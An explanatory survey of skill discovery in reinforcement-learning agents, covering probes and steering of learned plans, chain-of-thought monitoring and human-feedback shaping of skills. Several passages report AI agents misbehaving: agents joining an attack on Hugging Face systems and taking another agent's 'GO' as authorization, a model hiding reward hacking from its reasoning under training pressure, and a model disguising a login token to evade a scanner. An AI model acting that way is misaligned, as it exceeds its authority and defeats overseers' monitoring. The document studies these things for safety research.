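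The message board also changed which subgoals were worth pursuing. An agent working alone needs only what helps with its own test, but once hundreds of agents with different tests were sharing results, they gained most from methods that would work for all of them. Wijk and colleagues found agents working on such methods in large joint projects. Some agents even risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. This supports the first premise of the argument about skills, that agents keep subgoals that serve many tasks. However, these agents favored such subgoals because they were pooling their problems, not because of a method for discovering skills.

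### Managers, workers and a shared library

The agents on the board also developed a division of labour like the one in feudal reinforcement learning. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point worked on something that traced back to an assignment from PHASEONE[big].

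In HIRO, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method, a worker learns to reach a target without any penalty for the harm it does on the way. Agents that could reason about right and wrong behaved similarly in an incident involving Hugging Face's systems. One agent wrote that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on those systems and stopped. Another agent, which had no authority to give the order, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and carried on.

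Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. They were a minority of the agents that found the board. More than 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack joined in.

The board also served as a library of skills. The investigators identified at least 5,855 shared files, including tools that other agents picked up and used. Conventions spread the same way. One agent set up a personal mailbox but never received a message. A few hours later, another had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded, and asked others to reply in its inbox. A third noticed a fourth agent's inbox and copied the idea. The library could outlast the agents that contributed to it. PHASEONE[big] had started by taking over the notes of an earlier agent that had less time left on the same task.

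These details may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making errors and siding with the agents it was reading about.

### How often does this happen?

Published incidents are a biased sample, because people rarely write reports about runs in which an agent did its job. Grigera Naón counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list in October 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count as 44 across several developers. Calculating a rate from either count would require the total number of runs. Both counts may also be too low, because incidents can go unnoticed, as the wallet case did for three months. ROME's developers trained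 it on more than a million recorded runs but don't say how many involved mining.

The Hugging Face investigation comes closest to providing a rate. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part, but most of the others may never have come across the board. Among agents active on it at the time, over 90% took part. The lower figure reflects how often agents had the opportunity as much as how inclined they were to take it.

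An agent's behavior also depends on its set-up. OpenAI ran the test without the protections its public products have. It later built a new test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Companies could publish more figures like this. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI already has a model reviewing tens of millions of its coding agents' runs.

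All of these incidents involve language models, which learned about money, passwords and computer networks from text written by people. A robot trained with DIAYN or METRA has no such knowledge, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether its skills would tend towards acquiring resources. Disempower-Grid doesn't provide that evidence either, because its assistants chose among single moves and were rewarded for helping someone.

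A direct test could use the four rooms with one key and a visitor who also needs it. One group of agents would learn skills without a task and another would have only single moves. Both would then get the same mixture of tasks, most of which wouldn't need the key. The researchers would count how often agents in each group took the key when the task didn't require it, how long they kept it after they no longer needed it, and how often the visitor was left outside. They would also have to report every run in which the agent didn't take the key.

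## Inspecting learned subgoals and skills

A robot that often takes the key may need it to get the parcel, may have learned to collect keys, or may be heading for the corner where the key happens to lie. Counting how often it takes the key doesn't distinguish between these aims. An inspector can try to tell them apart by watching the robot's behaviour, measuring the activity inside its neural network or, if it uses a language model, reading what it writes.

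Claims about a subgoal such as "get the key" also differ in how much evidence they need:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The network represents the subgoal | Someone can read it from the network's activity better than from the map alone |
| The subgoal drives behaviour | Changing that activity changes where the robot goes |
| It is the only subgoal | No other aim is needed to explain the robot's choices |

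The last claim often matters most for safety, since a robot fetching the key for the parcel could also be keeping the key from the visitor. It is also the hardest to support, because it requires evidence that something is absent.

### Running every skill

The simplest way to inspect skills is to run each one and record what it does. Suppose the robot has 50 skills. Outside the store room it can be in 207 states, counting those with and without the key, so trying every skill from every state takes 10,350 runs, which a simulator can handle.

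An inspector cannot test every continuous code. METRA's codes are directions, and each code in a Google study described below consists of eight numbers. Trying ten values for each of the eight numbers gives 100 million codes. Running each code for one minute from a single starting state would take about 190 years, and the codes in between would still be untested. Nearby codes often produce similar behaviour, but a small change could send the robot across the spill instead of round it.

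A skill's starting state complicates inspection as much as its code does. METRA's humanoid skills mostly failed when the robot started somewhere new. A high-level policy constantly creates new starting states because each skill begins where the last one ended, and fifty skills can form more than 300 million sequences of five.

Sampling easily misses rare failures. If a skill crosses the spill from one in 1,000 starting states, an inspector who watches 100 runs from random states has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The inspector would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the failure.

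Behaviour can also fit several aims equally well. The agent in CoinRun seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. An inspector can likewise move the key, and a robot that still walks to the corner where the key used to be wasn't pursuing the key. But each test can only distinguish between explanations the inspector has thought of.

### Reading a plan from activations

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce while it runs. To interpret them, researchers often train a probe, a very simple second model that takes activations as input and predicts a label the researchers chose.

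*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without being given a program for predicting the effects of its moves.

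For every square, the probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, so the possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The probe used that square's 32 activations in one layer of the network, with one weight per activation for each answer. These 160 weights are too few to compute much of a plan. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board alone. The probes that used activations did far better, so the network had computed something about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

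The probe's answers, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Activations can also explain behaviour that looks pointless. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that a similar agent sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo. The plan that a probe read from the agent's activations changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The paper concludes that the agent had learned to pace because pacing gave the network more time to improve its plan.

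### Changing the plan

A plan that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the agent does. To find out, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, and then see whether the agent acts on it. Bush and colleagues steered their agent in this way. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the test on random steps of difficult levels, using the smallest change that gives the reading they want:

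h′ = h + p × max(0, m − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's list of weights for one answer, h·p is the current reading for that answer, and m is the reading they want. If the current reading is 10, m is 30 and ‖p‖² is 4, they add 5 times p to h, which raises the reading by 5 × 4 = 20, to 30.

They tried this with four kinds of label. The accuracy column gives the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100.

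| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Edits that changed the agent's action as intended | Same, in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box fairly well, but editing the representation it read almost never changed what the agent did. Someone who checked only the probes' accuracy would have found four representations and could easily have assumed that all four affected the agent's behavior.

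A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent isn't using a representation. The agent resisted pushing a box where it would obviously get stuck, so the best-case figure for boxes counts an edit as successful if any of the other directions worked. The researchers also edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan. Stronger edits sometimes made the agent move at random.

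When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The box directions therefore drove its behaviour, but something else in the network produced them. If the robot in the four rooms worked like this, deleting the route across the spill from its current plan would help only until it planned again.

It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues compare its method to a search that runs from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network stored the values of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't compare them. If they are right, the network has a plan that controls its moves but is not an inner optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because their definition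 requires such a search.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went beyond probes and described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found groups of units that each represent pushing a box in one direction. High activation at a square means a box there will go that way. The connections between these units extend a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and obstacles produce negative values. An inspector who knows this much about a network can say how it builds a plan, as well as what the plan is. But Sokoban's rules are simple, and the network in the 2024 study had only 1.29 million adjustable weights.

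### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

Box pushes have an obvious place on the board, but a skill lasts for many steps and may not correspond to any one square. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for skills inside autoregressive models, which predict the next item in a sequence from everything that came before. The models in this Google study predicted an agent's actions, as language models predict words.

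The training data were recordings of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. The recordings included what each agent observed and did, but no rewards and no labels for where it was going. Visiting a wrong colour ended the episode. The study used two settings:

| | Grid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Moves one cell at a time | Four-legged robot with eight joints |
| Layout | 7 by 7 cells, eight colours, four walls | 4 by 4 cells, four colours, one wall |
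| One subgoal | Visit two particular colours in turn | Visit one colour |
| Training tasks | Three subgoals | Three subgoals |
| Test task | Six subgoals | Four subgoals |

In both test tasks, every change from one subgoal to the next was new to the model. The ant, for example, had to go straight from colour 0 to colour 1, which it never did in training.

In the grid, a linear probe predicted the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. Its accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the model's layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable because an expert's first few steps often fit more than one subgoal, and the probe's confidence in the right answer grew as the expert went on. The probe was reading the model's estimate of the expert's subgoal, so further tests were needed to find out whether the same information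 could steer the model's own behaviour.

For those tests, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next, and U is a table of weights. Each subgoal had its own U, trained using the true labels while the model itself stayed unchanged. When these controllers were switched on in the right order, the model completed the test tasks with a high success rate.

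The probe could read the subgoal from any layer between the middle and the end, but controllers worked best in the middle, probably because later layers are already turning the subgoal into individual moves. An inspector who correctly finds the subgoal in the last layer might therefore be unable to change the behaviour from there.

### Finding skills without labels

Nobody has labels for skills that an agent has invented. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover both the skills and the moments when one gave way to another. They first froze the trained model, so that its weights could no longer change. The metacontroller then worked through recorded runs as follows:

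1. An encoder takes in the whole run, including what happens later, and proposes a code of eight numbers at each step.
2. A switching gate sets a number β between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the proposed code replaces the current one.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code into a controller U, which changes the frozen model's activations at mid-depth.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, gate and decoder so that the model predicts the expert's next action more accurately.

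The gate follows a simple rule:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × old code

With β = 0 the old code stays, and with β = 1 the proposed code replaces it. Training also penalizes the information in each proposed code. Random noise incurs no penalty, so training favors sending real information only when the subgoal changes.

The gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to about 1, although the training objective didn't require this. The jumps matched the experts' true changes of subgoal almost perfectly, even for the ant, whose joints move continuously.

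The codes also had meanings, but not very reliable ones. The researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached the blue cell, then inserted them partway through runs in other layouts. This raised the share of runs that reached the intended cell from 23% to 36%. In a similar test, inserting a code for colour 1 raised the success rate for going there straight after colour 0 from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influenced where the ant went, but an inspector who labelled one "go to blue" would be right in roughly a third of runs. Some of the failures may come from the random sampling the researchers used to collect the codes.

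### One success in a million tries

The study's main purpose was to help agents learn long tasks. In the test tasks, the agent gets a reward only after it completes every subgoal in order. If the trained model samples actions one at a time from its own predictions, it succeeds about once in a million tries, because it mostly repeats sequences from the recordings. Ordinary reinforcement learning then has almost no successes to learn from.

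Kobayashi and colleagues instead applied reinforcement learning to the codes, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. They replaced the encoder, which requires future information, with a policy that uses only past information to pick a code. The codes act as options, each lasting until the gate opens and the policy picks another.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. If every code led reliably to one of the grid's four subgoals, a policy that chose codes at random would get all six subgoals right about once in 4,096 (4⁶) tries. The real codes were less reliable, but the method still reached a high success rate in both settings within a million episodes. Standard training on single actions failed, as did an older method for discovering options from recordings. A version that picked a new code at every step had early successes but did not improve further.

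This design helps inspection because the frozen model and the decoder don't change during internal reinforcement learning, so a given code continues to produce the same controller. An inspector could study the codes before training and then record which ones the policy comes to select most often. With METRA, by contrast, the meaning of a code drifts during training.

### When the structure disappears

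These results depended on freezing the model first. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried training the model and the metacontroller together, without freezing the model. In the grid, both started from scratch. In the ant setting, the researchers started from the already trained model but let it change. For most strengths of the information penalty, the gate switched only once, at the start of a run. Internal reinforcement learning with the resulting codes had a success rate close to zero.

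The study doesn't fully explain the collapse, but the design suggests a reason. The encoder sees the whole run in advance, so it can encode the entire route in the first code if the model is free to learn to decode it. A frozen model can't learn this. It responds well to controllers that match the subgoals it already represents, so the metacontroller has to send them one after another.

An inspector who saw a single switch might conclude that the agent had only one subgoal, even though its behaviour still passed through several. The inspector couldn't detect this mistake from the training objective, because training minimized it in both cases. Many of the agents described in earlier sections, including HIRO and the option-critic, also learn their two levels together. They use different methods, so this result doesn't show that their skills are unreadable, but it is a good reason not to assume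 that an agent's internal codes will match the steps a person would describe.

The researchers recognized the collapse by comparing the switches with subgoals they already knew. An inspector without such labels might look for a sudden improvement in the model's predictions while lowering the penalty on information. With the frozen model, this jump came at about the point where the switches began to match the subgoals. The jointly trained model showed no such jump. The researchers did not use the jump to find unknown subgoals.

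### Subgoals that nobody listed

A probe can identify only the subgoals it has labels for. If its labels are "key", "store-room door" and "parcel", it will assign one of those three, perhaps with low confidence, even when the robot is heading for the visitor's coat. The metacontroller uses no preset labels, which makes it more promising for agents that invent their own skills. But it learns from recorded runs, so it would probably have no code for a skill that the agent uses only in circumstances missing from the recordings.

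To argue that an agent has only one subgoal, an inspector would have to show that this subgoal explains nearly all of the agent's behaviour. None of these studies comes close. Even in the best case, about one in six edits to the box directions failed, and inserted codes sent the ant to the wrong place or to no target in most runs. These failures leave open the possibility of a hidden subgoal but don't show that there was one.

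The models in the Google study were also small, with four to eight layers in most experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues cite one study that found evidence of planning in a language model as it wrote rhyming poems, and another that found some information about the next four tokens in hidden activations. They suggest trying metacontrollers on large language models but haven't tested whether the switching would still be clean there.

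### Plans written in words

Agents that use language models often write their subgoals down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computation in a single step, so on a hard problem it writes an intermediate result and then uses it as input. Inspectors have some reason to trust the resulting text, known as a chain of thought, because the model uses it to reach its answer. But a subgoal that the model can form without intermediate steps may never appear there.

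Training can also remove a subgoal from the text without removing it from the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

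| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would think the problem had shrunk by a tenth, when it had grown by a quarter. Someone who searched for words about hacking would be misled even more.

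The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by leaving it out of the text, and training reinforced whichever worked. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning the hack. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

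Written reasoning is therefore much better at revealing a subgoal than at ruling one out. If a model writes "find the private solutions" and then looks for them, an inspector has good evidence of what it was doing. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when it came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

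### Reasoning that stays inside the network

Some designs may leave less written reasoning to inspect. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is "recurrent depth", according to reports that Kahn (2026) discusses in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. A model that uses recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next word, so it can do more computation between written steps.

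Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn.

The Sokoban agent does something similar on a tiny scale. Its three layers run three times before each move without producing any text, and researchers can still read its plan. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the rules of the game and could guess that the network would represent where boxes were going. With a general-purpose model, an inspector would have to guess which of many possible subgoals to train a probe for.

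### Watching whole runs

An inspector can see some subgoals only by looking at many actions together. OpenAI reached this conclusion in 2026 after its long-running model got around several restrictions. The company's existing controls judged one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others.

OpenAI describes how the model got past a scanner that looked for a login token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the full token never appeared in one place for the scanner to find. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they gave the model access that nobody would have approved.

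OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The company also made it easier for users to look through long sessions themselves.

The new safeguards did better when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, but they still missed some less serious actions. In one case, the model tried to shut down every process it could on one machine because its commands had frozen, but the attempt timed out. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its original actions. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's false alarm rate, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

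The model had openly described getting round the scanner, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, which makes such behaviour easier for a monitor to detect. The Google run suggests that companies could lose this advantage if they trained a model to satisfy the monitor, because the model might learn to stop mentioning the behaviour while continuing it.

A monitor that reads one run at a time could also miss a subgoal that several agents share. On the message board in the Hugging Face incident, one agent could collect information that made sense only as part of another agent's plan. A monitor would have to connect their runs to see the plan.

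Robots present a different difficulty because most of them write nothing. A monitor for the robot in the four rooms would have a record of its movements and the skill codes it used. This record might show that code 17 always comes just before the robot picks up the key, but someone would still have to find out whether code 17 means "get the key", "go to the north-east corner" or something nobody has a name for.

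## Shaping skills with human feedback while they are learned

An inspector may find that code 17 takes the robot across the spill, but by then the robot has already learned to cross it. People can also intervene earlier, while the agent is still discovering its skills.

The outcome alone often doesn't show whether a skill is acceptable. The humanoid that carries a glass of water on its back still delivers the water, so someone has to tell the agent what is wrong with its method. Researchers have asked people for several kinds of help, from a list of forbidden states to choices between examples of behaviour.

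### Rules written in advance

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, decided what counted as unsafe before training began. Their simulated robot used two arms to handle a box on a table. A state was unsafe if:

- a joint went beyond 95% of its limits
- a joint turned faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact pressed on the robot with a force of 100 newtons or more
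- a hand moved faster than 2 metres per second
- the box left the area the robot could reach

A network called a safety critic learns to predict violations:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to break a limit in three steps, Q_safe is 0.9³, or 0.73. If it has a one in ten chance of doing so, Q_safe is 0.07. Training then adjusts the skills to increase

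Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε)

Q_skill is the discovery reward the agent can expect, here LSD's reward for distance. The designer chooses ε, the level of risk to allow. Training raises the weight λ while the predicted risk is above ε and lowers it while the risk is below ε.

A high-level policy would later run the skills in sequence, so the robot practised random sequences of three skills. When Kim and colleagues changed how long each skill ran, the share of runs without a violation stayed almost constant. It fell gradually as runs grew longer than those in training, but remained above 90%.

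Kim and colleagues then trained high-level policies to move and turn the box, without giving them any information about safety. These policies learned faster with the safe skills than with skills discovered without constraints, which broke a limit in almost every run. The researchers suggest that the constraints sped up learning by leaving fewer behaviours to search through.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes URSA, a method that applies fixed constraints to real robots, which can damage themselves by falling. The user writes a cost function that is zero or negative only in safe states, and URSA tries to keep the discounted total cost of every skill at or below zero. If some safe states have negative costs, a skill could meet this limit and still briefly enter an unsafe state, because time spent in those safe states would offset the visit.

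Fixed rules cover only the problems people anticipated. A robot with a rule against the spill could still break the vase, and few people would think to forbid carrying a glass on one's back. Rules can also forbid too much. Kim and colleagues point out that their rule about the box's position might not suit a robot whose task is to throw things.

### Marking out good places

People often recognise bad behaviour that they wouldn't have thought to prohibit. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) therefore uses human preferences instead of rules. In its example, a cooking robot practising varied skills with a kitchen knife learns to hurt someone, because it has no reason to treat a person differently from anything else it can affect.

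Their method, CDP, learns a reward r̂ from a person's choices between pairs of examples and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred region is then

every state s with r̂(s) ≥ β

where β is a threshold that the designer sets. The agent assigns its skills to different parts of this region, explores it further and asks for more choices.

The tests of CDP used a square room and a simulated person who preferred states close to a goal in the top right corner. Given a full set of states and the true reward, CDP put all its skills in that corner, while the method it builds on spread its skills evenly. In a more realistic test, the agent had to explore for itself and learn the reward from the simulated person's choices, and it still visited the corner more than the comparison methods did.

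The choices can also be used to learn which differences between skills matter. The simulated runner Half Cheetah learned no relevant skills when the method compared its raw joint positions and velocities. Hussonnois and colleagues then had the method compare states using the last hidden layer of the preference network, and the runner learned to move backwards, as the simulated person preferred, at various speeds.

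CDP's weakness is that it selects where skills end but not the routes they take. If the preferred region is the store room, every skill may cross the spill to get there. In a later test by the same researchers, CDP chose safe goals but reached some of them through hazardous areas.

### Judging the whole route

Human-Aligned Skill Discovery, or HaSD, addresses this by rewarding the agent for acceptable behaviour at every step. Hussonnois and colleagues add two rewards together:

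r = α × r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The second term is LSD's reward for distance in the direction of the skill code. The first is a reward learned from people's choices, and α sets how much it counts. To learn r̂, the method assumes that people choose between two stretches of behaviour with probability

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals of r̂ over each stretch. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 2 and 0, it is 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. (This is the same assumption that can lead a method to confuse means with ends.)

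At first α is zero, because an untrained agent does little worth comparing. Once the agent has some coherent skills, the person starts choosing between examples of them. As the agent learns new skills, the person compares examples of those too, and so can object to a hazard that nobody foresaw.

The spill example shows what α does. From the key, LSD's reward was 12 for walking straight across the spill and 10 for going around it. Suppose r̂ has correctly learned that people dislike the crossing and gives it a total of −5.

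| α | Across the spill | Round the spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The robot goes round only if α is above 0.4. With a lower α it crosses, even though the preference model is right.

The main test used a circular room with four hazardous areas. After the agents had learned their skills, a new high-level policy chose a skill at each step to reach randomly placed goals. Its only reward was for reaching the goal, and nobody told it about the hazards. The results cover 1,000 goals and nine training runs:

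| Method | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no feedback | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL, with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, with a reward learned from choices | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no feedback | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reduced the cost by 44%, while its success rate fell by one percentage point. SMERL, an older method, first secures a high reward and then adds variety. The version that learned from choices had the lowest cost, but its skills covered too little of the room, so they could not reach almost a third of the goals.

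This is good evidence that skills can carry a preference into a task whose reward omits it. But the simulated person's reward increased with distance travelled and fell by 1 for each step in a hazard, so it partly rewarded the same thing as LSD, and a long trip through a hazard could in principle earn more reward than a short, safe one. This may be why SMERL with the true reward had a higher cost than the version that learned from choices.

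The benefit also depends on having enough feedback. In a separate test with only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills were about as well aligned as LSD's.

A program made most of the comparisons. In the only test with people, the researchers themselves made 1,400 choices in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to simulate a person during skill discovery. The results were similar to those with the true reward but noisier. The researchers already knew the task and judged still images of the agent's path. A still image can show that a path crosses a hazard, but people comparing ways to carry a glass of water would need to see the movement.

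### Naming kinds of behaviour

Choosing between two examples works less well when people want many different kinds of skill. A football-playing robot needs to run and to kick the ball, and neither is better than the other. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to look at one stretch of behaviour at a time and either name its category, such as "running", or mark it as irrelevant.

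They compare this with asking about one category at a time, for example which of two stretches looks more like running. The answer helps only if one stretch shows running and the other doesn't. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is spread evenly over the categories. Their formulas then give these chances that a single question is informative:

| Relevant categories | Label | Comparison |
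|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 11% |
| 16 | 50% | 3% |

The method, SRSD, trains a network to predict the labels. Part of each skill code specifies a category, and the agent gets more reward when the network predicts that category from its behaviour. This reward is added to one for exploring and one for making skills distinguishable, and its weight rises as labels come in. Unlike an ordinary skill code, this part of the code has a known meaning, so a person can set it to ask for "running".

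Labelling is inefficient when the relevant behaviour is rare. When SRSD picked stretches at random, only 2% of the labels for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, went to relevant behaviour. SRSD therefore uses its own predictions to pick roughly equal numbers of stretches from each category, which raised the share of labels going to relevant behaviour above half for every robot tested.

In a room divided into sectors, with each sector treated as a category, HaSD's coverage became much worse once there were four or more sectors, while SRSD covered as many as 16 fairly evenly. With 1,400 simulated labels, SRSD also generally beat earlier methods on walking, running and jumping tasks. However, the categories in those tests were the tasks themselves, so the labels gave SRSD information about the test that methods without feedback didn't have.

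The researchers also gave 400 labels themselves, which took about 20 minutes, and got skills that looked similar to those from simulated labels. Yet even on this simple task, their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the program that simulated human feedback rejected paths that ended just outside a target sector, while people often accepted them.

A category also gives little information about safety. A robot that runs through the spill would still be labeled as running, so people would need a separate label for running in dangerous places.

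### What a crowd agrees on

Feedback that people gave for other purposes may contain a safety rule that nobody wrote down. One tenant of the four rooms might want the robot to fetch the post and another to water the plants, but both would prefer examples in which it avoids the spill. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract such a shared rule and apply it to new tasks.

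They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, person) = r_user(s, a, person) + r_share(s, a)

Each person's reward has two parts: r_user, which differs between people, and a safety term, which is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Over L steps, a more useful example can gain a person at most 2L times the largest possible value of r_user. If K is larger than that, everyone prefers every safe example to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on unlimited choices will then give every safe example a higher reward than every unsafe one.

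This learned reward also contains people's separate goals, which can interfere when it is added to the reward for a new task. If most of the choices came from the tenant who wants the post, the learned reward pulls the robot towards the letterbox whatever the new task is.

Lin and Brown instead turn the choices into skills. A network reads a batch of comparisons from one person and infers a code for what that person seems to want. The method learns a policy for each code, then freezes these policies. For a new task, a high-level policy picks among them using only the task reward. This relies on the assumption that skills people approved of will follow the shared rule.

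The tests used six simulated robots and tasks. In the table, a reward of 0 matches a random agent and a reward of 1 matches an agent that knows the true safety rule. A cost of 1 matches the agent that ignores safety.

| What the agent uses | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The task reward and the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| The task reward plus the crowd's reward, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
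| Skills from the crowd, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills from the crowd, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed at least 97% of the violations on average and kept most of the task reward. They also performed well when one goal accounted for ten times as many choices as each of the others. They did worst when hazards appeared in new places in every episode. In that case, 17% of the violations remained with one version and 7% with the other.

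A small language test gave a similar result. The agent had to choose between two replies about pets, and some replies contained harmful text. An agent trained only on the task reward scored 0.95 but chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. An agent using the crowd method scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful reply. If harmful text was equally likely to appear in the reply the task favoured and in the other, 0.75 is the highest score an agent could get while avoiding all harmful replies.

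The evidence has two important gaps. All the preferences were synthetic, so the experiments don't show that real crowds share a safety rule clearly enough for a program to find it. The experiments also used a penalty of K = 10, because larger penalties made it hard for the robots to explore. With rewards of up to 1 per step and examples of 64 steps, as in one of the tasks, the proof requires K to be above 128, so it doesn't explain why the method worked with K = 10.

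People may also agree on what is dangerous but differ in how much danger they accept. Lin and Brown show that the shared rule is then the most permissive person's limit. If one tenant would accept three steps in the spill and the others would accept none, they all agree only that more than three steps is too many.

### Variety and alignment

HaSD's α sets the trade-off between variety and alignment. As α rises, the skills avoid more hazards but cover less of the room. The right balance is hard to know in advance, and retraining with different values would require more human feedback. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can change the balance after training without giving more feedback.

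This is convenient, but it also lets users switch alignment off. At α = 0 the skills resemble LSD's, and at a negative value the agent could learn skills that people dislike. The researchers recommend keeping α positive. The adjustable version also worked at values between those it had trained on but failed outside that range, so a user who wants extra caution can't simply raise α beyond it.

*SLIM* (2024) combines rewards in another way, using several critics instead of one. The aim is to learn varied and safe robot-arm skills without having to spend much effort balancing the rewards. This makes training easier, but someone still has to decide what to do when the safe skill and the varied skill differ.

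More alignment doesn't always reduce the variety of skills. In CDP's tests with Half Cheetah, speeds varied most between skills at β = 0.5. With a low β, the robot learned mostly short movements, which were easier. In another HaSD test, people were assumed to prefer robots that pushed a box a long way. All five robots moved the box to more places with HaSD than with LSD, because the feedback led them to vary how they moved the box.

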